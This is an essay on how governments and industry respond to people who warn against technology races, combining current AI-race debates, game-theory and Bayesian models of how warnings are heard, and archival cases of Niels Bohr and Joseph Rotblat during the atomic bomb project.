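# How governments and industry treat people who warn against a technology race

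## Who warns against a technology race, and how their treatment can be judged

States and companies often compete to develop powerful technologies, and some people object to the competition itself. Physicists raised such objections about nuclear weapons from 1944. Researchers, campaigners and company executives now raise them about artificial intelligence (AI). Those in power have adopted some of these warnings, ignored others, and sometimes punished the people who gave them.

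A small case from Washington shows how mixed the response to such warnings can be. On 29 April 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, held a public discussion at the Capitol with two researchers based in North America and two in China. All four agreed that prominent warnings of human extinction from AI were not exaggerated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected on X that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard, in a post quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). *Bessent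 says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October Bessent was still complaining of "alarmism without solutions" but also planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. No evidence links that plan to the panel.

### Race framing and its critics

Race framing means describing a technology's development as a contest that one side must win. Bessent used it in September 2026 when he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," as quoted in The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. A critic of the race is a person or body that argues against developing a technology as a contest between states or firms, or argues for slowing the contest or governing it jointly.

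The definition excludes some people who sound similar. Some warn about AI without objecting to the race. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that bankers' fears that advanced models could knock out US payment systems helped draw Bessent into the subject, but the bankers' warning did not include a call to slow down. Others reject the image of a race but still talk of winning. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, denies that AI has a clear finish line or a medal for first place, yet says that the United States and China both need to "win the AI future".

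Four kinds of critic warn against the race, and they differ in what they know and what they can lose. An insider scientist or employee has seen the work first-hand but depends on an employer for a salary and sometimes on a government for a security clearance. An outside campaigner, such as the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who sat on the Sanders panel, can speak freely but has less access. An official adviser, such as Xue Lan, another panellist, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, holds a position that a government can take away. An executive of a competing firm has access to ministers but also an obvious commercial interest, which gives listeners a reason to question the executive's motives that they don't have with a junior engineer.

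People move between these positions, so it is safer to classify each statement than the person who made it. J. Robert Oppenheimer was both an insider and an official adviser. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued in 2024 that democracies should build powerful AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. In September 2026 he joined other executives in calling for slower work on the most advanced models.

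### The case against racing

Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, gave an early warning about an AI race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished talk of a race from an actual race and assessed the dangers of each, including corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage collaboration. Fellow researchers received the paper well, and it shared the best-paper award at a 2018 conference on AI and ethics.

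Making an advanced system safe takes time, so a developer who fears that a rival will finish first skips some of that work, and the rival does the same. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that racing countries keep more secrets and find it harder to cooperate on safety research. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everyone.

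There is a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had paired participants choose each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Neither preregistered hypothesis held. Players chose the unsafe option about as often under the 60 per cent ceiling as under the 90 per cent ceiling, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

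In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were a little under twice as high after the opponent had made one. The odds were also higher when a participant had fallen behind, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. These results fit the critics' account, but every pair in the experiment was racing, so there was no comparison group of people who were not.

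The argument that an AI race could cause war starts from uncertainty about which side is stronger. Governments cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, so both sides may think they would win. Competition also speeds up military AI, which leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage might strike first. Rendall and colleagues concede that leaders who regard superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as science fiction are unlikely to fight over it. They also find it hard to imagine either China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed state over research that looks harmless.

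Other critics worry about who gains power from the contest. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, calls the arms-race story a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage. The story also serves as an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a hearing that year that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules.

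Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, calls the race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in an essay covered in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. She argues that leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race will act accordingly. Her argument holds only if the rival is not already racing, and the evidence for that is suggestive at best. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they point out that Washington has loosened its limits on chip sales to China. Transformer notes that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said that they are pursuing it.

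Much of this evidence also relies on one scholar, Ó hÉigeartaigh. He co-wrote the 2018 paper, Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that actors linked to the United States built the race narrative, and the Transformer article draws on a study he co-wrote. These works should not count as three independent readings of Chinese intentions.

### What defenders of competition reply

One country's restraint does not by itself slow its rivals. Rendall and colleagues concede that a treaty would need monitoring that states might refuse, and that better algorithms may in the long run make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. A lead may also be safer in some hands than in others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought that expects AI systems to take over AI research, so that even a small lead grows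 until nobody can close it. On that view, it matters enormously whether a democracy or a dictatorship gets there first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead could be "cashed in" for extra safety work at the critical moment. Slowing down also has drawbacks beyond delaying any benefits of the technology. In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the ambiguous period before AGI is itself dangerous, which is a reason to get through it quickly.

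Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to watch the United States pull ahead without attacking, and Washington to use its lead to improve safety. They say the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. The dispute therefore rests largely on predictions about whether the rival would hold back if given the chance and whether the winner would do the same. Informed people can disagree about both, so an official who rejects a critic's advice on these grounds has not mistreated the critic.

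### A ladder of reception

Reception is how those in power respond to a warning. Their responses can be ranked roughly from most to least welcoming, and each leaves a different kind of evidence.

| Reception | What those in power do | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Change course as the critic asked | A decision, and documents that connect it to the warning |
| Engagement | Hear the critic and address the argument, even if they disagree | Minutes, hearings, written replies |
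| Polite neglect | Receive the warning and do nothing with it | Proof of receipt, then silence |
| Dismissal | Reject the warning without answering its argument | Public or private statements |
| Exclusion | Remove critics from advisory or decision-making roles, or never admit them | Membership lists, invitations, records of meetings |
| Attack on motive or loyalty | Say that the critic gains from the warning, or serves a rival | Speeches, posts, advertisements |
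| Retaliation | Impose a penalty because the critic spoke | A lost job or clearance, or legal action, with evidence of the reason |

The order is only approximate, because a senator can withstand an accusation of disloyalty, whereas quiet exclusion may permanently end an adviser's influence. Polite neglect is the hardest to judge, since officials receive far more warnings than they can act on. Political scientists call deliberate neglect "agenda denial", which Cobb and Ross defined in 1997 as the process by which issues that deserve consideration "fail to get taken seriously". The definition appears in *Analyzing the Net Neutrality Debate Through Awareness of Agenda Denial*, which applies it to a dispute over internet regulation.

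One warning can meet several of these responses at once. In Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash*, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, called Sanders's concerns overstated but said he respected them. He objected to discussing them in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party, which is an unfriendly form of engagement. A conservative commentator in the same article made a loyalty attack, calling Sanders a communist looking to Beijing for leadership. Doug Kelly, whose American Edge Project receives funding from Meta, claimed that Chinese propagandists were trying to turn Americans against data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". This is a softer loyalty attack that casts Sanders as a rival's dupe rather than its servant. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*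 (Stan, 2026) reported that Sanders planned a bipartisan session on 16 September, where fellow senators could hear the argument directly from Tegmark, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

Critics of the race also attack motives. Transformer reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but the claim may still be true. The same applies when an executive asks for regulation and others accuse him of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve the firms they are meant to restrain.

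### Telling mistreatment from disagreement

Four questions help in judging how people who warn against a technology race are treated. The first is whether anyone answered their argument. Bessent's post about global standards is a borderline case. His theory is that American leadership provides safety, but he does not address the panel's claim that nobody knows how to control the systems now being built.

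One way to judge a critic's treatment is to check whether similar people who acted the same way, but had done nothing to threaten a powerful interest, escaped the same penalty. Brian Martin, an Australian social scientist who has written several books on dissent, calls this the double standard test. Sanders was in effect applying it when he mentioned Trump's meeting with Xi. The comparison is imperfect because a president negotiates for the state, unlike a senator hosting a panel. Finding a fair comparison is usually the difficult part of applying the test.

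A dismissal a week after a public warning looks more like retaliation than one three years later, although an employer may wait before retaliating, and a quick dismissal may be a coincidence. It also matters whether there is another documented reason. A poor appraisal written before the critic spoke is much stronger evidence than one written afterwards. Complaints about character need particular caution, because Martin finds that institutions often describe the people they suppress as touchy, abrasive or paranoid. Still, some critics really are abrasive, and a security breach can justify dismissal even when the person responsible is a critic.

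Even answers to all four questions seldom settle a case. *Advice for dissident scholars* says there is never final proof of suppression, only strong circumstantial evidence. The answers also don't show whether the critic was right, since an employer can mistreat someone whose warning was mistaken, and a government can hear a correct warning fairly and still reject it.

### The cases that history keeps

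Generalising from single cases is also difficult. Martin, in *Suppression of dissent in science*, observes that many attacks on dissident scientists have been documented but that there is no standard framework for studying them. Researchers mostly work from the cases they already know, which tend to be the dramatic ones. Critics who lost their careers get biographies, so their cases are easy to find. A critic whose memo quietly changed a policy may be mentioned only in the minutes of a meeting, and few people look for critics whose predicted disasters never happened.

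Incomplete records can greatly exaggerate how often people are punished for warning against a race. Suppose that 100 people give such warnings and the authorities punish ten of them. If historians record eight of those ten but only nine of the other ninety, punishment will appear in eight of the seventeen known cases, or nearly half, when the true rate was one in ten.

Martin notes that most attacks on critics never become public, so the known cases can also understate how often critics are attacked. A settlement or a quietly withdrawn invitation may leave no record. The chilling effect, in which people stay silent because they expect a penalty for speaking, leaves even less evidence because they never give a warning. Adjusting the famous cases up or down cannot correct for both overstatement and understatement. A better starting point is a list of critics drawn up before anyone knew what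 would happen to them, such as the full membership of an advisory committee, or everyone who signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

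## Theory: why a rival changes how a warning is heard

A list of critics drawn up in advance could show how often those in power welcomed or punished a warning, but not why. Officials may believe that any restraint hands victory to the rival, they may doubt the person speaking, or their budgets and careers may depend on the programme the critic wants to slow. All three explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions, so evidence can count against one without counting against the others.

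### Two views of the same contest

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a compact way to write down what an official believes. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to the official's own country and the second is its value to the rival, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

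Prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Own country holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Own country races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Assurance game:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Own country holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Own country races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they both held back. In the assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, the best choice depends on what the rival does. If the numbers measure real quantities, a country should hold back whenever it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. The tables differ only in whether a country would rather race alone or have nobody race.

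An official who sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma expects the rival to race regardless, so a critic's proposal that both countries slow down sounds like a proposal to stop alone and drop from 2 to 1. The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, responded this way to an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, objecting that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). An official who sees the race as an assurance game has more reason to listen, because the right choice depends on things the critic may know, such as how dangerous the technology is and whether inspectors could detect cheating.

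The political scientist Robert Jervis used both games to explain why states that only want to keep what they have still arm against each other. His explanation was the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) observes that leaders who overlook this will read a rival's complaints as proof of bad intentions. At a 1949 Senate hearing on the North Atlantic Treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which felt targeted should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Leaders who think this way could easily come to suspect a fellow citizen who repeats the rival's complaints, and this may be one source of the loyalty attack.

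Sometimes the option of restraint disappears before anyone can argue for it. Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, and if both did. It favoured building and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

Suspicion of a rival can also be correct. British leaders in the 1930s believed Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about how the First World War had started. Jervis describes their policy as well designed for a Germany that wanted to preserve the existing order, but disastrous for the Germany they faced. So an official who hears a call for restraint as a call to lose may be judging the rival accurately.

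### How perceived danger changes the game

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) try to state when such a race is a prisoner's dilemma. They model two evenly matched countries that can each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. Let A be the value of getting there first, B the value of coming second, and c the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. Let x be the chance, below one half, that a country at the normal pace still beats an accelerating rival. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. When c is greater, joint restraint is stable as well as joint acceleration, as in the assurance game. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 20.

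Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks and rewards the same way, and they list differing perceptions among the limits of their model. Critics and officials often disagree about those risks and rewards. A critic who puts c at 50 and an official who puts it at 5 can accept the same formula and reach opposite conclusions, and each may find the other's position baffling.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an online essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar result with fewer terms. It answers the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that nobody can safely stop unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". On the essay's assumptions, the race becomes an assurance game once the probability of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from catastrophe. Ash's figure is therefore right only if D is no larger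 than W. If D is nine times W, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this definition, a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. Because the formula has no term for the danger of the technology itself, an official who reasons this way has no way to weigh a warning about it. The paper concludes that this kind of competition pushes everyone into a high-risk position, and does not recommend that outcome.

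Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing undermines itself. It rests on the assumption that superintelligence would overwhelm a great power's armed forces, but a system that powerful would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. But they take no position on how likely loss of control is, and the formulas above require that probability.

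### Enmity, closeness and information

A rival also affects how much risk people are willing to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity and ranges from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

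Capability varies at random between 0 and a ceiling, μ. When the ceiling is low, skill matters little compared with cutting corners. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety then raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and the gain from winning rather than losing is s times e. But the cut also adds risk in the one race out of n that the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses full safety.

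With two teams and both μ and e set to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams halve their enmity (e), both choose full safety and the risk disappears. Real contests are less simple, but the model shows how race framing could do harm without anyone being reckless. Persuading a team that a rival's victory would be ruinous raises e, which makes cutting safety the rational choice. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

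The distance between the competitors also matters. Roussel and colleagues give each state a choice between pausing and racing, and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Two states that are nearly level are the most likely to race, because each sees a chance to pull ahead. When the gap is wide, the leader may pause while the state behind keeps going. Jervis noticed something similar in the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety could survive a Soviet lead, whereas advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

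Theorists disagree about whether it helps to know how advanced a rival is. In the two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent once the teams learn their capabilities, because a team takes more risks when its position is weak or the contest is close. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find instead that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival has time to react. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, and the danger grows as the leading firm moves further ahead of safety research. The firms always race when the risk is low and always hold back when it is high, while at levels in between either behaviour can persist.

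Much of the difference between the two models comes from their assumptions about time. The teams in the 2013 model choose once, while the firms in the 2026 model watch and respond. An insider who reveals how advanced a laboratory's work has become could therefore either speed up a race or help to slow it. An official may worry about the disclosure without trying to silence the insider.

If officials' beliefs about a rival affect how they respond to warnings, a critic with the same evidence should get a worse hearing when officials think the rival is close behind or certain to cheat. The hearing should improve when inspection starts to look workable, and officials should begin to ask how an agreement would operate instead of repeating that the country must not lose. If officials changed their estimates of the rival but kept treating critics the same way, that would be evidence against this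 explanation.

The 1983 article *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts scholars use them to explain. Governments are also made up of people with different views, some of whom may talk about the rival because it is a convenient argument. Private records are therefore better evidence of what officials believed than speeches are.

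### What listeners make of the speaker

Even an official who wants to know about danger has to decide how far to trust the person warning of it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much the warning should count. Let a be the chance that this person would give the warning if the danger were real, and b the chance that they would give it if the danger were not real. The odds of danger after the warning equal the odds before it multiplied by a/b.

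Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. The speaker would give a warning 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real (a = 0.8) and 10 per cent of the time if it were not (b = 0.1), so a/b is 8. The warning raises the odds to 8 to 9, a probability of 47 per cent. If the listener instead suspects that the speaker profits from alarm and would probably give the warning even if the danger were not real, so that b is 0.6, the same warning raises the probability only to 13 per cent.

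A motive attack raises the audience's estimate of b. The attacker suggests that the speaker would have said the same thing in a safe world. If the audience accepts this, the warning becomes almost worthless as evidence, even though the attacker hasn't shown that it is false. Sometimes the suggestion is fair. Fudenberg and Koh mention the objection that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the profits of established firms, and a listener who knows that a speaker's firm would benefit has good reason to raise b somewhat.

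The discount for self-interest can be large enough to change which game the official thinks the country is playing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a formula for the probability of catastrophe above which the race is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. For an official who considers catastrophe four times as bad as victory is good, that threshold is 20 per cent. If a real danger means certain catastrophe, a trusted warning raises the official's belief in the danger from 10 per cent to 47 per cent, which makes joint restraint worth pursuing. With the discount, the belief rises only to 13 per cent, and the official still sees a prisoner's dilemma.

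This reasoning applies to testimony, where the listener relies on the speaker's word, and much less to an argument the listener can check. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has seven authors, two of whom list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause since 2023. That affiliation is a reason to examine the paper's assumptions, including the 15 per cent risk, but it doesn't affect whether the algebra is correct.

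More critics make a warning more credible only if their judgements are independent. Two independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio (a/b) of 8, would raise belief from 10 per cent to 88 per cent. If the second critic only repeats the first, belief should stay at 47 per cent, the level it reached after the first warning.

### What penalties do to warnings and to silence

Penalties also affect a and b, because they change who is willing to speak. The table shows how a listener who starts from the same 10 per cent belief should revise it after hearing a warning and after hearing none.

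| Situation | a | b | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted speaker, no penalty | 0.8 | 0.1 | 47% | 2% |
| Listener suspects self-interest | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% | 5% |
| Penalty deters false alarms more | 0.2 | 0.02 | 53% | 8% |
| Penalty deters both equally | 0.2 | 0.025 | 47% | 8% |
| Penalty deters true warnings more | 0.2 | 0.08 | 22% | 9% |

When a penalty deters false alarms more than true ones, a warning becomes slightly more convincing, because a speaker who risks a career is probably sincere. But warnings also become much rarer, and the chance that anyone hears about a real danger falls from 80 per cent to 20. Silence also becomes less reassuring, since a listener who hears no warning now puts the probability of danger at 8 per cent instead of 2.

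The gain in credibility disappears if the penalty deters true and false warnings equally, and it becomes a loss if the penalty mainly deters true ones. The second case could easily happen, because insiders usually have more to lose than a commentator who invents a danger. A warning then raises belief in the danger only to 22 per cent, and critics are rarer and less convincing.

All these figures are for a listener who knows about the penalty. A minister who does not know that the staff are frightened will interpret their silence as if they were free to speak, and will put the probability of danger at about 2 per cent when it should be 8 or 9. The chilling effect can therefore mislead the people who impose the penalties. The example is also simplified, because danger is either real or not and the listener has exact values for a and b, which nobody has in practice, so it shows the direction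 of each effect better than its size.

If listeners reason in roughly this way, they should believe a speaker less when the speaker stands to gain and more when speaking out harms the speaker. Experiments can test this by giving different audiences the same message from different speakers. If audiences discount a disinterested scientist as heavily as a competing executive, the speaker's apparent interest does not explain their response.

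### Budgets, careers and open decisions

Officials and advisers have interests of their own. A large programme creates jobs, contracts and expertise, and many of the people who understand it best soon depend on it. When the government asks some of them whether the programme is dangerous, their advice can favour it even if they are honest, because people who doubt a programme are less likely to join it or rise within it.

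Jervis points out that cooperation becomes especially hard when pressure from a military-industrial complex leads a state to value arms for their own sake. To see why in the assurance table, suppose that an official's department gains 1.5 points whenever the country races, whatever the rival does. For that official, racing alone is worth 4.5 and joint restraint 4, while racing against a racing rival is worth 3.5 and holding back alone 1. Racing is then better for the official whatever the rival does, so the official is in a prisoner's dilemma even though the country is in an assurance game, and will hear the critic as a player in that dilemma would.

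The same pressure affects what officials learn about the rival. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying over China with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the case for dropping AI safeguards survives because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. A researcher trying to separate interest from honest belief would have to compare people who see the rival the same way but depend on the programme to different degrees.

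Institutional interests can also help a critic. Jervis notes that pressing needs at home make arms more costly and cooperation more attractive. A finance ministry looking for savings, or a military service that would prefer a different weapon, may welcome a warning that the programme's managers dismiss.

Whether anyone acts on advice also depends on when it arrives. The American political scientist John Kingdon described this in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He distinguished the problems officials are paying attention to, the proposals specialists have ready, and the political mood. When these come together, a policy window opens for a short time, and officials can adopt a proposal that is ready. Some windows are predictable, such as those opened by a budget vote or the expiry of a treaty. Others follow an accident or a change of government.

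A critic who says only that a race is dangerous may find no official with a decision to make. Proposing a draft inspection clause during negotiations gives the critic a better chance of being heard. The theory is easy to misuse because a historian who knows the outcome can find a favorable moment behind every success. A fair test would list the dates of the decisions first and then check whether critics did better around them.

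### Factors predicted to matter

- Perceived rivalry: critics should get a worse hearing as the rival seems closer or less willing to stop. An unchanged reception after officials revise their view of the rival would count against this.
- Apparent interest: a warning should persuade less when the speaker would gain from it. Equal trust in interested and disinterested speakers giving the same message would count against this.
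- Insider status: the public should find insiders more convincing, because they are better placed to know, while employers should penalise them more, because they threaten the programme and depend on it. Similar treatment of insiders and outsiders would count against both halves.
- Cost to the speaker: costly warnings should be rarer, and more persuasive if the cost deters false alarms most. If audiences give no extra weight to people who risked their jobs, the second half fails.
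- Timing: a specific proposal should travel further while a relevant decision is open. An equal rate of adoption at other times would count against this.

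## Government archives: atomic scientists and the hydrogen bomb, 1944-1954

The first critics of a nuclear arms race worked inside the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the atomic bomb. Officials discussed these critics in letters, minutes and security files that they did not expect outsiders to read, so historians can often tell what a minister or general thought of them, and when. Historians can also use these records to distinguish how officials responded to a warning from how they treated the person who gave it.

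### Niels Bohr's approach to Churchill and Roosevelt

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943 and joined the British team on the atomic bomb project. Early in 1944 he began to argue that Britain and the United States should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. According to *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006), he thought secrecy would destroy the trust of a wartime ally and ruin any chance of negotiating international control. In a memorandum of March 1945 he warned that an offer made after competitive preparations were well advanced might look like coercion.

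Bohr wanted to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill privately. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British side of the project, sympathised with him, and Felix Frankfurter, a US Supreme Court justice, took his ideas to Roosevelt. Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944, when the prime minister was busy preparing for D-Day. Bohr's "inarticulate whisper" defeated him, as Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, had feared. Churchill asked his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, whether Bohr was talking about politics or physics. Churchill added that the new bomb would simply be bigger than existing ones and would not change the principles of war (DeGroot, 2013, *Politics or physics?*).

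Bohr's follow-up letter, printed as *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), did not make his case much clearer. It is mostly about the laboratories and Anglo-American friendship. He touched on future competition and control in one sentence, left the decision to the statesmen, and did not mention the Soviet Union.

Roosevelt received Bohr warmly on 26 August and promised to raise his ideas with Churchill. On 19 September Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a memorandum at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. They rejected the suggestion that the world should be told about the bomb project, code-named "tube alloys" by the British, with the aim of reaching an international agreement. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure there was "no leakage of information particularly to the Russians", in the words of *The Roosevelt-Churchill ”Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944). Churchill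 told Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

The leaders had partly misunderstood the proposal they rejected. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, explained in a 1964 talk that Bohr wanted a confidential approach to Stalin, and a public announcement only if the powers reached agreement (edited by Meade, 2023, in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, misunderstood Bohr more seriously. In *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), he wrote that he believed Bohr favoured immediate disclosure, using the bomb as a threat against Germany, and joint British and American control after the war.

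Bohr came under suspicion because the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza had invited him to Moscow and because he had discussed the bomb with Frankfurter, who had no clearance. But Bohr had written his refusal to Kapitza in close cooperation with the British Secret Service. When Roosevelt asked on 22 September whether Bohr was trusted, Bush and Cherwell both vouched for him. The next day Bush discussed the matter with General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, and both saw little danger that Bohr would be indiscreet about the more secret work, according to Bush's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944). Bohr kept his freedom and his place on the project, but according to Oppenheimer, the affair ended Bohr's communication with the president and seriously impeded his communication with the US government.

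Roosevelt's neglect of Bohr's argument partly reflects how he made atomic policy. Bush complained that the president was discussing post-war atomic relations with Britain without consulting his own advisers. Bush worried that too close a partnership with Britain could damage relations with Russia, but he did not feel able to say so in front of Cherwell. The order to investigate Bohr is better evidence of hostility towards Bohr himself.

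Churchill was right that Soviet intelligence might take an interest in Bohr. In November 1945 it sent the physicist Yakov Terletsky to Copenhagen with 22 questions (Wellerstein, 2012, *What Bohr told Beria*). Bohr revealed almost nothing beyond the Smyth Report, the American government's published account of the bomb project. When Terletsky asked exactly how many neutrons a splitting atom releases, Bohr said only that it was more than two. He spoke much more freely about international control.

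Nobody can know whether Bohr's plan would have worked. Oppenheimer admired it but saw nothing in Stalin's behaviour that offered any hope. In 1946 the United States proposed international control in a plan that Oppenheimer helped to write and in which Wellerstein sees Bohr's influence. By then the United States had used the bomb, and Bohr thought the chance to involve the Russians from the start had gone.

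### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, asked its head, James Chadwick, for permission to go home rather than propose a policy. In the best-known version of the story, he left on grounds of conscience because Germany had given up its bomb. Rotblat gave that version himself in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article. He also described his shock at hearing Groves remark over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, and recalled Bohr's warnings about a future arms race.

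Chadwick obtained Rotblat's release but also told him that there was a thick security dossier on him. According to Rotblat, intelligence officers suspected him of planning to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. He had broken a security rule by visiting an acquaintance in Santa Fe, although Chadwick had given him permission. Rotblat refuted the rest by showing that the dates in the file were wrong. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. A box of his papers then disappeared on the train to New York. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that the spying accusation kept him out of the United States until 1964.

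If this account is accurate, the secrecy order kept a critic from influencing his colleagues. The accusation is harder to classify as retaliation. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989), Rotblat said agents had followed him for months. The surveillance must have begun before he asked to leave, although the story about his planned return could have come later.

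Rotblat's memory was not consistent on every point. In the 1989 interview he recalled Groves saying that subduing the Russians was one purpose of the project, not that it was the real one. The historian Stan Norris found that Groves did visit Los Alamos in March 1944, but noted that Rotblat stayed for another eight months, which makes the news about Germany a likelier reason for him to leave. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive*, a 2013 article in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, adds that Rotblat's own papers contradict parts of his account.

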